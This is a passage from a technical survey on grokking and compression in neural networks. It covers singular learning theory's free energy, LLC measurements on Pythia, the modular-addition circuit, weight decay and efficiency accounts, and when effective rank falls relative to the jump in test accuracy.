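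Urdshals and colleagues therefore tested the link on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to 90,000. They rounded each model's weights to a limited set of values and found the fewest values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Models with a higher estimated LLC needed more values. The relationship was close to linear over a wide range of checkpoints, with a straight line accounting for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98).

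They also split weight matrices into products of smaller ones and dropped the weakest directions. Models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less of this too, though the relationship flattened late in training for the largest model. When they removed attention heads at random, the curves were too irregular to compare with the LLC. The connection may depend on the method of compression, since Manning-Coe and colleagues found no relationship between the LLC and how many small weights they could remove.

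The close fit is weaker evidence than the R² suggests. The LLC and the number of values needed both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate. Urdshals and colleagues got similar curves when they plotted the number of values against the training step instead of the LLC. The theory also assumes a tiny tolerance, while the tolerance of 0.5 used in the experiment allows the typical probability of the correct token to fall by about 39%. Other tolerances gave similar results, however.

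The direction of the change matters more for the compression claim. As these models trained, their weights became harder to compress.

### How a switch can be sudden

Singular learning theory explains sudden change most clearly for a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights instead of settling on one. The probabilities it starts with are called the prior. The learner multiplies each one by how well that setting predicts the data, then rescales the results to get the posterior.

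Suppose a solution has an average loss L on n examples, measured with natural logarithms. The data multiply its prior probability by e^(−nL). Nearby settings with a loss within about 1/n of L get nearly the same factor, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The whole region therefore has a posterior weight of roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free energy formula, to leading order:

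F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight. The free energy formula also gives the length of a two-part code, in which nL is the length of the encoded data and λ ln n is the length of the encoded model.

Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ that is 10 higher. The complex solution shortens the description of the data by 0.01n but lengthens the description of the model by 10 ln n.

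| Examples, n | Saving on the data | Extra cost of the model | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 76.0 | overwhelmingly for the simple solution |
| 8,600 | 86 | 90.6 | about 100 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | even |
| 9,600 | 96 | 91.7 | about 75 to 1 for the complex solution |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99.0 | overwhelmingly for the complex solution |

The switch comes near n = 9,100, where n / ln n equals 10 / 0.01, or 1,000. The odds reverse within about 1,000 examples, even though neither solution changes, because the posterior depends exponentially on a difference that changes slowly.

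This switch lowers the loss but *increases* model complexity. At 20,000 examples, the complex solution uses 200 fewer units to encode the data and 99 more to encode the model, so the total code is 101 units shorter. If compression means a simpler model, the theory predicts the opposite here.

To leading order, growing data can only produce a switch to a solution with lower loss and higher λ. A solution with both lower loss and lower λ than the current one would have been ahead from the start. A solution with lower λ but higher loss falls further behind as n grows. Smaller terms in the formula, including the effect of the prior, can matter when there are few examples.

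If two solutions fit the training data equally well, as a memorising network and a generalising one can, the loss terms cancel and the solution with the lower λ has more posterior weight. With 1,000 examples and a λ gap of 10, the odds in its favour are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, to 1. The usual explanation of grokking requires this preference for the simpler solution.

But when two solutions have equal loss, the loss terms cancel and there is no critical point. A Bayesian learner with a fixed dataset would give most weight to the simpler solution immediately, without a long period of memorising first. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes the LLC, which ranks solutions with similar training losses, from the optimiser's movement through the weights, which determines when the network gets from one solution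 to another. The paper warns against treating the number of examples in the theory as training time. In its grokking experiments, the estimated LLC fell as test accuracy rose.

Under this theory, model complexity should therefore rise at a sudden gain when the network learns something that lowers its training loss, and fall when a rule replaces memorised answers that already fitted the training data.

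### Does gradient training follow the Bayesian picture?

Watanabe's results are exact for Bayesian learning, but ordinary training follows one path through the weights and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) compared Bayesian learning with ordinary training in a network small enough for them to calculate many of the answers.

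The network compresses six numbers, only one of which is active at a time, into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Its main weights form six arrows in a plane, one for each input. The network's standard solutions are regular polygons. In the pentagon, five arrows point to the corners and the sixth input has no direction of its own, whereas in the hexagon every input has one.

| Solution | Loss | λ |
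|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

As in the worked example, the hexagon has lower loss and higher complexity than the pentagon. The formula's two leading terms predict a switch at about 445 examples. With a correction for the prior, Chen, Lau and colleagues calculated a switch at 601. When they sampled from the posterior at different dataset sizes, hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples. This is strong evidence that the formula can predict a sudden switch at realistic sample sizes, at least for a Bayesian learner and a very small network.

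They also trained the network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting close to a four-cornered solution. The loss fell in steps separated by plateaus. Each plateau matched one of the known solutions, and the estimated LLC rose with each drop in loss. Loss and LLC therefore changed in the same directions as in the Bayesian picture.

Not every Bayesian switch matched a jump in training. With 1,000 examples, the hexagon has more posterior weight than the pentagon, yet Chen, Lau and colleagues never saw gradient descent go from one to the other. They suggest that some Bayesian switches join regions that are far apart or have high losses between them. They hypothesize that every jump in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but not the reverse. This is uncertain for two of the jumps they saw, because the Bayesian counterparts would occur at sample sizes too small for the formula to be reliable.

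Other work explains why the match is only partial. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that small steps with added random noise pull the weights towards more degenerate regions, much as Bayesian learning would. But *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that the noise in ordinary training varies with direction and position, and that training can get stuck where a Bayesian learner would not. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) describes the outcome as a Bayesian posterior reweighted by how easily training can reach each region. Training may therefore miss weights with a short description because they are hard to reach.

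Sudden drops also have an explanation that doesn't involve description length at all. Levine presents a model by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli of a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps. From suitable starting weights, the network learns each pattern in the data separately. If s is the strength of a pattern in the data and a is the strength the network has learned so far, then

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

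where τ sets the time scale. Growth is slow when a is small because a multiplies the right-hand side. For s = 1 and a starting value of 0.001, the network reaches half strength after about 3.5τ. From a starting value of 0.000001 it takes about 6.9τ. In both cases, the rise from 10% to 90% takes only about 2.2τ, so a smaller start lengthens the plateau without making the jump any slower.

Several patterns of different strengths produce a staircase, and the network's overall map gains a dimension at each step. Model complexity rises at each step here too, but the plateaus come from slow growth near zero, not from a choice between shorter and longer codes. Levine lists the relation between this staircase and the Bayesian one as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that the plateaus lie near saddle points, where the loss can still decrease and the ordinary definition of the LLC does not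 apply.

Lakkapragada tested whether free energy can also predict how long a jump takes. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which a reaction's rate depends exponentially on the energy barrier molecules have to cross. If grokking worked similarly, the logarithm of the delay before generalising should vary linearly with the change in free energy.

Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Their delays varied with the change in free energy in the direction Lakkapragada expected, but the R² was low, so this change accounted for little of the variation. The sample also left out the 332 networks that didn't grok during training, some of which might have grokked after a longer delay.

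A second test, on 60 networks of the polygon type, gave a slope in the opposite direction. The slope changed sign under a different rule for detecting jumps, and Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive. Both experiments used the difference in free energy between the start and end of a jump and did not measure the barrier itself. In chemistry, that difference determines which state is more stable, not how quickly a reaction reaches it.

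## Is grokking a fall in complexity?

The theory most clearly predicts a simpler model in grokking, because a rule replaces memorised answers that already fitted the training data. Grokking networks are also small enough for researchers to analyse their inner workings and check what the simpler model consists of.

### The original experiments

Power and colleagues used a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input symbols). The division run that took a million steps was an extreme case. Most of their other runs used weight decay and lasted at most 100,000 steps.

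The delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. In one task, the network had to combine rearrangements of five objects. When it trained on 25–30% of the possible equations, each percentage point less data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes that time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much more data, the training and test curves ran closer together.

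The network failed to generalise on some rules. One was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where it failed even when it trained on 95% of the equations. In Python, this rule is only about ten characters longer than addition, so a short description in an ordinary programming language is not enough for grokking. Presumably the network also needs a compact way to carry out the rule with its weights, and training has to find it.

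### How the network adds

Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition and found the numbers arranged in a circle. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what the circle does. They trained a one-layer transformer with strong weight decay on 30% of the sums modulo 113.

The network treats numbers as rotations. It represents a number a by the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the start, just as 113 leads back to 0. With k = 1, for example, 100 and 20 together make 120 steps around a circle of 113, which ends at the position of 7. The calculation has four steps:

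1. The embeddings turn a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle of the network multiplies these values to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This equals 1 for the right answer and is smaller for all others.
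4. The network adds up these cosines over several frequencies. The sums are its logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities.

One frequency would barely separate the answers, because the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong one 0.998. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong one about 2.6, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another.

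The resulting weights are compact. The matrix that maps the 512 neurons to the 113 answers could have a rank as high as 113, but ten directions reproduce it with an error below 0.55%. These directions are a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Removing the five frequencies from the logits reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues found a version of this algorithm in every network that generalised when trained with weight decay. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. But the algorithm doesn't have to be this compact. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer networks without attention used about half as many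 frequencies as there are numbers. For 113 numbers that is 56, every distinct frequency available.

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could track its growth during training. They computed the test loss using only the five frequencies, and the training loss with those five removed. Removing them disables the algorithm but barely affects memorised answers, which draw on all frequencies.

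| Period | Epochs | Training loss without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five frequencies | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The network had therefore learned much of the rule while it still failed on unseen sums. Its memorised answers also pushed the logits for those sums towards wrong answers, and test performance jumped as the memorisation disappeared. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and faster during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both.

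### Why weight decay can favour the rule

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the mechanism with a model that has only two weights. The model predicts w₁a + w₂b and trains on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. If training first reaches 1.8 and 0.2, the model computes 3 + 1 as 5.6. The squares of these weights sum to 3.28, compared with 2 if both weights were 1. Weight decay slowly moves the weights along the line of perfect fits until both are close to 1, at which point the model can add. In the experiment, the training loss was very low after 10 steps, but the test loss took a few hundred steps to fall.

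This works because the correct rule happens to have the smallest weights. If the correct rule were 1.8a + 0.2b, it would fit the same example, but weight decay would lead the model away from it.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to networks in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They call the parts of a network that carry out a calculation a circuit, and assume one circuit memorises while another follows the rule. Once the network gets all the training answers right, it can still lower its loss by enlarging its logits, which makes it more confident. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller weights.

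Suppose the rule supplies a share g of the logits and memory supplies the rest, m = 1 − g, and that memory needs weights twice as large to produce the same logits. If logits grow in proportion to the weights, the penalty is proportional to g² + 4m². This is lowest at g = 0.8, so the network ends up using both the rule and memory. If logits grow with the square of the weights, as they do when two layers grow together, the penalty is proportional to g + 4m, which is lowest when the rule supplies all of the logits.

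Efficiency explains why the network eventually relies on the rule, but not why it does so late. The delay also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than it memorizes the training data. Varma and colleagues varied each condition in a simple simulation. The test loss never fell when the rule was less efficient than memorization, and it fell together with the training loss when the network learned both circuits equally fast.

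Just as a lookup table grows with every example, a network needs larger weights to memorise more examples, while the weights it needs for the rule stay the same size. So there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that relied almost entirely on the rule did not.

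They also predicted that a network could lose the rule after learning it. To test this, they took networks that had generalised perfectly and continued training them on a subset of the same data. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, and the threshold was the same for all strengths of weight decay. This is strong evidence for the account, because the smaller dataset contained nothing that contradicted the rule and was only easier to memorise. Near this threshold, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with intermediate test accuracy, as a mixture of circuits would produce.

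### The size of the weights

Varma and colleagues measure efficiency by the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had already used the norm to explain grokking. In their account, the training loss is low for any norm above a certain value, but the test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights fits its training data quickly and generalises only after weight decay brings the norm down to that range.

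*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) supports a threshold of this kind. Five networks of equal width but different design generalised when their typical weight was about 0.022, with a spread of 15%. The norm also helps explain how long the delay lasts. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes how weight decay, acting alone, shrinks the norm exponentially, so doubling the decay should halve the time to reach a given threshold.

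But the norm is a poor measure of description length. Doubling all the weights doubles the norm but adds at most one bit per weight to the description. A network without nonlinear steps computes a single linear function however many layers it has, and its norm can take any value. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, use the example of the linear network to argue for a different measure of complexity.

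### Counting linear pieces

Their alternative is the linear mapping number, which estimates how many different linear functions a network uses. They take two inputs and move from one to the other in a straight line. If the output also moves in a straight line, the network applies the same linear function to both inputs. They fit a line to the output at 21 points along the way and score the fit from 0 to 1.

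Doing this for all pairs of inputs gives a square table. If the inputs fall into c equal groups, with a perfect fit inside each group and none between groups, the table has c equal nonzero eigenvalues. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark apply the effective rank formula to the eigenvalues to get a count, which is c in this example.

They trained small networks with weight decay on addition modulo 31, rearrangements of four objects, and the bitwise XOR of two five-digit binary numbers, which gives 1 wherever the digits differ. On all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily between memorising and generalising, and its relationship with the test loss was nearly linear. The norm's relationship with the test loss was more complicated.

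The choice of layer matters, because the measure fell steadily only in the first hidden layer. In the embeddings and the second hidden layer, it levelled off soon after memorisation. A low value also does not prove that a network has generalised, since an untrained network is nearly linear too.

On XOR, the linear mapping number rose again after the network had generalised, from about 15 to about 20, and then fell. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark suspect that the network switched between two correct solutions. For each of the five digits, it can treat 0,1 and 1,0 as one case, which gives three cases per digit and 15 in total, or as two cases, which gives four per digit and 20 in total. Liu and colleagues did not look inside the network to confirm the switch. If they are right, a network can become more complex without losing its ability to generalise.

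### How short a file can describe the network?

DeMoss and colleagues come closest to measuring description length itself, by simplifying a network's weights and measuring the size of the compressed file. For each weight matrix, they keep the directions with the largest singular values until those values add up to a chosen share of the total. They use this form only if it needs fewer numbers than the full matrix. They then round the numbers to multiples of a chosen step and, if the training loss stays within the tolerance, compress the result with bzip2, a standard compression program. They use the results to choose other shares and rounding steps to try, and keep the smallest file.

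A 128 by 512 weight matrix contains 65,536 numbers. If ten directions are enough, 10 × (128 + 512) = 6,400 numbers describe it. The saving disappears above 102 directions.

The main experiments let the loss, measured with natural logarithms, rise by up to 1. A rise of 1 reduces the typical probability of the right answer to 37% of its previous value. This is a generous tolerance, but guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.7, so a network whose loss started near zero still has to keep most of its fit to the training data. Other tolerances changed the file sizes but not the overall pattern.

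DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, and measured the file size of each network's weights after simplifying and compressing them. In the regularised networks, whose training included penalties that limit complexity, the file size rose during memorisation, peaked, and fell as the networks generalised. In the unregularised networks, which never generalised, it rose to a high level and stayed there. Simplifying the weights first made the files 30 to 40 times smaller than direct compression did, which made this difference visible. When the researchers ran bzip2 on the unsimplified weights, the file sizes hardly changed during training.

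Even so, the files were too large to guarantee generalisation. DeMoss and colleagues use a formula that limits the expected test error to the training error plus the square root of roughly K/2n, where K is the description length and n is the number of examples. With 20% of the 12,769 equations, the second term reaches 1 at about 5,100 bits, which makes the limit useless. None of their networks compressed to less than that, so the evidence is in how the sizes rose and fell rather than in the sizes themselves.

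Besides applying weight decay, the regulariser adds random noise to the weights whenever the network computes an answer, which makes very fine detail in the weights useless. It also penalises the spectral entropy of the weight matrices, which is the logarithm of their effective rank. All the regularised networks grokked, and those trained with the full regulariser had the lowest rank and the smallest files.

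That result is partly built in, because the penalty reduces the number of strong directions and the measurement then drops the weak ones. Similarly, the noise makes the weights tolerate rounding, and the measurement then rounds them. Networks trained with weight decay alone are a fairer test. When DeMoss and colleagues measured these networks using only rounding, they no longer saw a clear rise and fall in complexity for addition and subtraction. They attribute this to the looser estimate of complexity, which was about twice as large. That is plausible, but it means that the fall depends on counting low rank as simplicity.

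*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) reports a similar pattern using another estimate of description length. The complexity of networks with up to a billion weights fell as they learned to generalise and rose as they overfitted. By contrast, the weights of the Pythia language models became harder to compress during training, so whether complexity rises or falls may depend on the measure as well as the task.

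### A measure that ignores shrinking

Zhang and colleagues use a complexity measure that weight decay cannot lower just by shrinking a layer's weights uniformly. They sort the weights of each layer into four equal groups by value and replace every weight with its group number, which doesn't change when the whole layer is multiplied by a constant. They then cut the layer into four-by-four blocks and look up how often small random programs produce each block. Rarer blocks count as more complex, and repeated blocks add little to the total.

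The complexity of their 48-layer transformer stayed high until step 1,000, dropped sharply by step 10,000, and was lowest at step 100,000. The weights changed from something like random noise to visible bands, so the fall in complexity is unlikely to be only a fall in the size of the weights. However, the network was trained with strong weight decay, which can also create bands by shrinking some directions more than others. The middle layers contributed almost nothing, which is less surprising because a single layer is enough for the task.

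The paper also contains a simplified model meant to explain the jump by free energy. The model explicitly penalises the number of active weights, and Zhang and colleagues say that it proves nothing about ordinary training. Its formulas also contradict their conclusion that more data eventually favours the generalising solution. They give the memorising solution a free energy of βp² ln n and the generalising one nε + βp ln n, where n is the amount of data, p is the modulus, β is the strength of the penalty and ε is a small remaining error. Because nε grows faster than any multiple of ln n, the memorising solution has the lower free energy when n is large enough.

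### Is a penalty on large weights necessary?

Nearly all of these falls in complexity come from networks trained on tasks with a compact exact rule, using a penalty that favors a form of simplicity. Both conditions make compression more likely, so it could result from the set-up rather than from grokking itself. Cases without the penalty are therefore important.

Weight decay clearly helps networks generalise. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained in the usual way on addition modulo 31 generalised in every run with a suitable amount of weight decay and in none of five runs without it. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that a network with 12,000 weights learned addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% with a decay of 0.1, and in none with a decay of 1. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some form of regularisation, but their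 runs lasted 40,000 epochs. Power and colleagues' network needed about a million steps to generalise without weight decay, so a negative result may only mean that a run was too short.

These failures may also have a more mundane cause. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that the main roles of weight decay are to prevent rounding errors and to stop the network from lowering its loss just by enlarging its logits. Suppose the right answer's logit is 22 higher than each of the other 112 logits. The network then gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + x), where x is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + x to exactly 1, so the loss is zero and learning stops. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) describes two remedies: a more stable formula for the probabilities, and training steps that cannot simply enlarge the logits. Both improved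 generalisation, as did more precise arithmetic.

This weakens the comparison in DeMoss and colleagues' experiments. Their unregularised networks may have stayed complex because nothing pushed them to simplify, or because rounding errors stopped their training.

Other networks grok while their weights grow, so grokking does not require a fall in the norm. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks without weight decay on modular arithmetic and on a polynomial. The networks grokked on both tasks, and the norm rose during training. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also found a steadily rising norm in networks that generalised on modular arithmetic. Bertolotti and Cazzola cite experiments by Golechha in which networks grokked even though the training objective rewarded larger weights.

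Kumar and colleagues explain the delay by a change in how the network learns. At first, each weight moves so little that the output is almost a linear function of the weights:

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ stands for the initial weights, and the gradient ∇f(w₀) acts as a fixed set of features. The network can fit its training data by combining these features, which researchers call lazy learning, but it generalises badly if the features don't suit the task. Later the weights move far enough to change the features, and the network generalises. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant prolongs the lazy period. By changing this constant alone, Kumar and colleagues could make grokking gradually disappear in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

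Their result rules out a falling weight norm as a general explanation of grokking, but it doesn't rule out compression. In the polynomial task, the right answer depends on only one direction in the input. The network's weight vectors start out spread evenly over all directions and become more aligned with that one. The weights' effective rank should therefore fall even as their norm rises.

Training without weight decay can still involve some pressure towards simplicity. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) attributes grokking without weight decay in classification tasks to a bias in the training procedure itself. It adds that, as far as its authors know, grokking does require weight decay in tasks with a numerical answer, but Kumar and colleagues' polynomial is a counterexample. Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation does not fully account for grokking without weight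 decay, and they suspect that a similar hidden bias favours the efficient circuit.

Nanda and colleagues also tried other forms of regularisation, and the results make it harder to say what kind of simplicity matters. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero, never led to grokking. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, led to grokking in all three runs at each of two settings. Some of the dropout networks reached a test loss below 10⁻⁸, yet their embeddings were far less concentrated on a few frequencies than those of networks trained with weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout requires redundancy, since any neuron may be missing. If so, these networks generalised even though their description is longer than the rule needs.

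Grokking can occur in models with no internal representation to compress. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves, but they still attribute it to a search guided by both error and complexity. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) explains it without complexity. In its linear model, training and test loss both fall steadily but at different speeds, so training accuracy reaches its threshold long before test accuracy does. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) likewise derives the length of the delay in a model without weight decay. Regularisation can change the delay there but isn't needed for it.

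A simplicity penalty may matter more for keeping the rule than for finding it. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network without weight decay generalised while its norm kept rising, but it stopped generalising with further training. With a small amount of weight decay, the norm fell or levelled off and the network continued to generalise.

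## Does compression come before, during or after the jump in grokking?

Most grokking networks end up simpler than they were when they had only memorised their data, but it is harder to say when they become simpler. The rise in accuracy and the fall in complexity both take time, so the order depends on which point of each curve a researcher compares.

Yunis and colleagues proposed in 2024 that compression coincides with the jump. Their work is now a chapter of Yunis's 2026 thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, which tracks the singular values and vectors of weight matrices through training. In their account, all of a grokking network's weight matrices reach low-rank solutions together, just as its loss on unseen data drops. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, disputes this, finding that compression ends long after the jump.

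### Dating the end of compression

Truong trained plain two-layer networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, from six random starting points in each setting. To vary how quickly the networks grokked, Truong fixed the weight norm at 1.00 to 1.40 times the norm at which an unconstrained network groks. Truong measured compression by the effective rank of the embedding matrix, computed from squared singular values.

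Truong identifies two training steps in each setting. The jump is the first step at which median test accuracy reaches 90%. The settling point is the first later step at which the rank has completed 90% of its fall from its value at the jump to its final value, which is the average over the last tenth of training. If the rank is 50 at the jump and 7 at the end, it has 43 left to fall, so it counts as settled when it reaches 7 + 4.3 = 11.3.

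| Weight norm (addition) | Rank at the jump | Final rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | about 46 | about 42 |
| 1.05 | about 48 | about 12 |
| Other settings that grokked quickly | about 50 | about 7 |
| Setting that grokked most slowly | about 10 | about 4 |

Truong summarises the rank at the jump as 3 to 5 times its final value, with a median of 3.3, although the examples above range from about 2.5 to 7. The rank settled a median of 18,000 steps after the jump for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to reach the jump. These delays shrink to about 11,000 steps if the rank counts as settled with 20% of its fall remaining, and grow to about 25,000 if only 5% may remain. They were above 10,000 steps at every tolerance Truong tried.

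The networks with a norm of 1.00 are a borderline case. At the jump they looked almost the same as the networks with a norm of 1.05, but their accuracy then levelled off near 99% and their rank hardly fell. A settling time would be meaningless for them, so Truong excludes any setting in which the rank falls by less than a quarter after the jump.

Truong also checks whether each run was long enough. If the rank is still falling when training stops, it has not settled, so the run has no settling date. A plateau can also be temporary. Some networks trained with ordinary weight decay grokked at a rank of about 22 and stayed there, but much later their weight norm roughly doubled and the rank collapsed to about 4. Truong therefore also tests whether the final stretch is flat, though this cannot rule out another collapse after training ends.

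The overstatement was smaller in a one-layer transformer. At the jump, the rank was typically 1.3 times its final value for the embedding and 1.5 times for the output weights. The median delay was about 27,000 steps. These figures are less certain, because only 16 of the 21 runs with a fixed norm generalised, and runs with the same norm could grok after 1,000 steps or after more than 100,000.

### Mostly compressed but not settled

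Truong then compared three networks under ordinary weight decay: the plain network, a transformer without LayerNorm, and the same transformer with it. LayerNorm is a common component that rescales each vector of activations to a standard mean and spread. For each network, Truong calculated how much of the total fall in rank had happened by the jump:

share = (rank at the start − rank at the jump) / (rank at the start − final rank)

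The share was 0.87 for the transformer without LayerNorm and 0.25 for the one with it. A share of 0.87 may seem to contradict a settling point that follows the jump, but the two numbers describe different parts of the curve. Suppose that each network starts with a rank of 50 and ends with a rank of 10:

| Network | Share of the fall done at the jump | Rank at the jump | Rank that counts as settled |
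|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Plain network | 0.66 | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| Transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 | 40.0 | 13.0 |

The transformer without LayerNorm has completed most of its compression at the jump, but its rank still has to fall from 15.2 to 10.5, and it may approach its final value slowly. The tolerance is a tenth of the remaining fall, so a smaller remaining fall requires the rank to come closer to its final value. In this network, the rank has to complete 98.7% of its whole fall to come within the tolerance.

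The direction of the LayerNorm effect is clearer than its size, since this comparison used few starting points and only 60,000 steps. The cause is unknown. Truong suspected that LayerNorm delays compression by making the network insensitive to the length of the embedding vectors. If so, a transformer that only rescaled each embedding vector should have had a share below 0.40, a threshold Truong set in advance. Its share was 0.90, so Truong rejected the explanation.

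Truong's results contradict Yunis and colleagues less directly than the paper suggests. Truong looks for the settling point only after the jump, so the method could not have found it earlier. The settling point also marks the end of compression, whereas Yunis and colleagues' report that low rank appears as the loss drops may describe the beginning. Both findings would fit a fall in rank that starts with the drop in loss and takes another 18,000 steps to finish.

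### Start, steepest point and end

Mehendale and Chopra measured when effective rank began to fall and when it fell fastest. They followed 29 transformers that grokked, saving a checkpoint every 250 steps, and defined the jump as the point where test accuracy reached 95%. Their weight decay multiplied every weight by 0.999 per step, so by step 4,000 the random starting weights had shrunk to 2% of their original size. This shrinkage alone lowered the effective rank of one large weight matrix to about 60% of its initial value, whether or not the network went on to grok.

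In the networks that grokked, the rank then fell a second time, more sharply. On average, this drop began about 1,900 steps before the jump, when test accuracy was already around 34%, and was steepest about 900 steps after the jump. About 63% of the drop came after the jump. In runs where the jump came later, the steepest point came later by almost the same number of steps, with a correlation of 0.99. From step 4,000 to the end of training, the rank fell by about 60% in these networks but by only 15–23% in networks that memorised without generalising.

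The early decay also affects how to interpret Truong's 0.87. That share is measured from the untrained network, so it may include compression that happens in every run and is unrelated to generalising. Mehendale and Chopra measured a different matrix, but their transformer also had strong weight decay and no LayerNorm.

They also counted how many directions of each matrix the network needed to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. This count fell earlier than the effective rank. For three of the four matrices, it was halfway through its fall 740 to 960 steps before the jump, when test accuracy was about 60%. The two measures can fall at different times because a weak direction can stop mattering to the outputs while it still adds to the effective rank.

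In all 45 runs of their simpler network, which had a single hidden layer, the effective rank began to fall only after the jump. On the main task, the delay averaged about 6,400 steps and the rank fell by only about 10% in total. Another count fell much further, even though the network kept using about as many directions. Soon after the jump, the number of directions needed to preserve *accuracy* dropped from about 110 to 65 out of 128, but the number needed to preserve the outputs stayed at about 122. The right answers had pulled further ahead of the wrong ones, so the network could lose more directions before any answer changed.

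### Frequencies, loops and dimensions

A network that has learned modular arithmetic represents numbers by frequencies, so researchers can also measure when its neurons begin to converge on the same one. Truong cites an early version of a study by Sivasankar, in which this convergence came about 1,700 steps before grokking on modular addition. The revised version, Sivasankar (2026), *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, withdraws the claims that this convergence causes or predicts grokking. The original significance test was faulty, and the revision does not re-examine addition, so the 1,700-step figure is no longer good evidence.

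The new experiments use multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113. For each neuron, Sivasankar averages the activation over all inputs that share an answer, then finds the strongest frequency in the resulting curve over possible answers. An agreement score is near 0 if these frequencies are random across neurons and 1 if they are all the same. Agreement begins when the score reaches 0.5 and stays there for 500 steps.

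The frequencies depend on the order in which the answers are listed. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. In this order, multiplying two numbers means adding their positions, counted from zero, so multiplication becomes addition and the learned frequencies are easy to see. Sivasankar applied the same score to the same activations in both orders:

| Modulus | Answers listed as powers | Answers in numerical order |
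|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,960 steps before the jump | 2,311 steps after |
| 97 | 1,237 steps before | 1,327 steps after |
| 113 | 405 steps before | 2,306 steps after |

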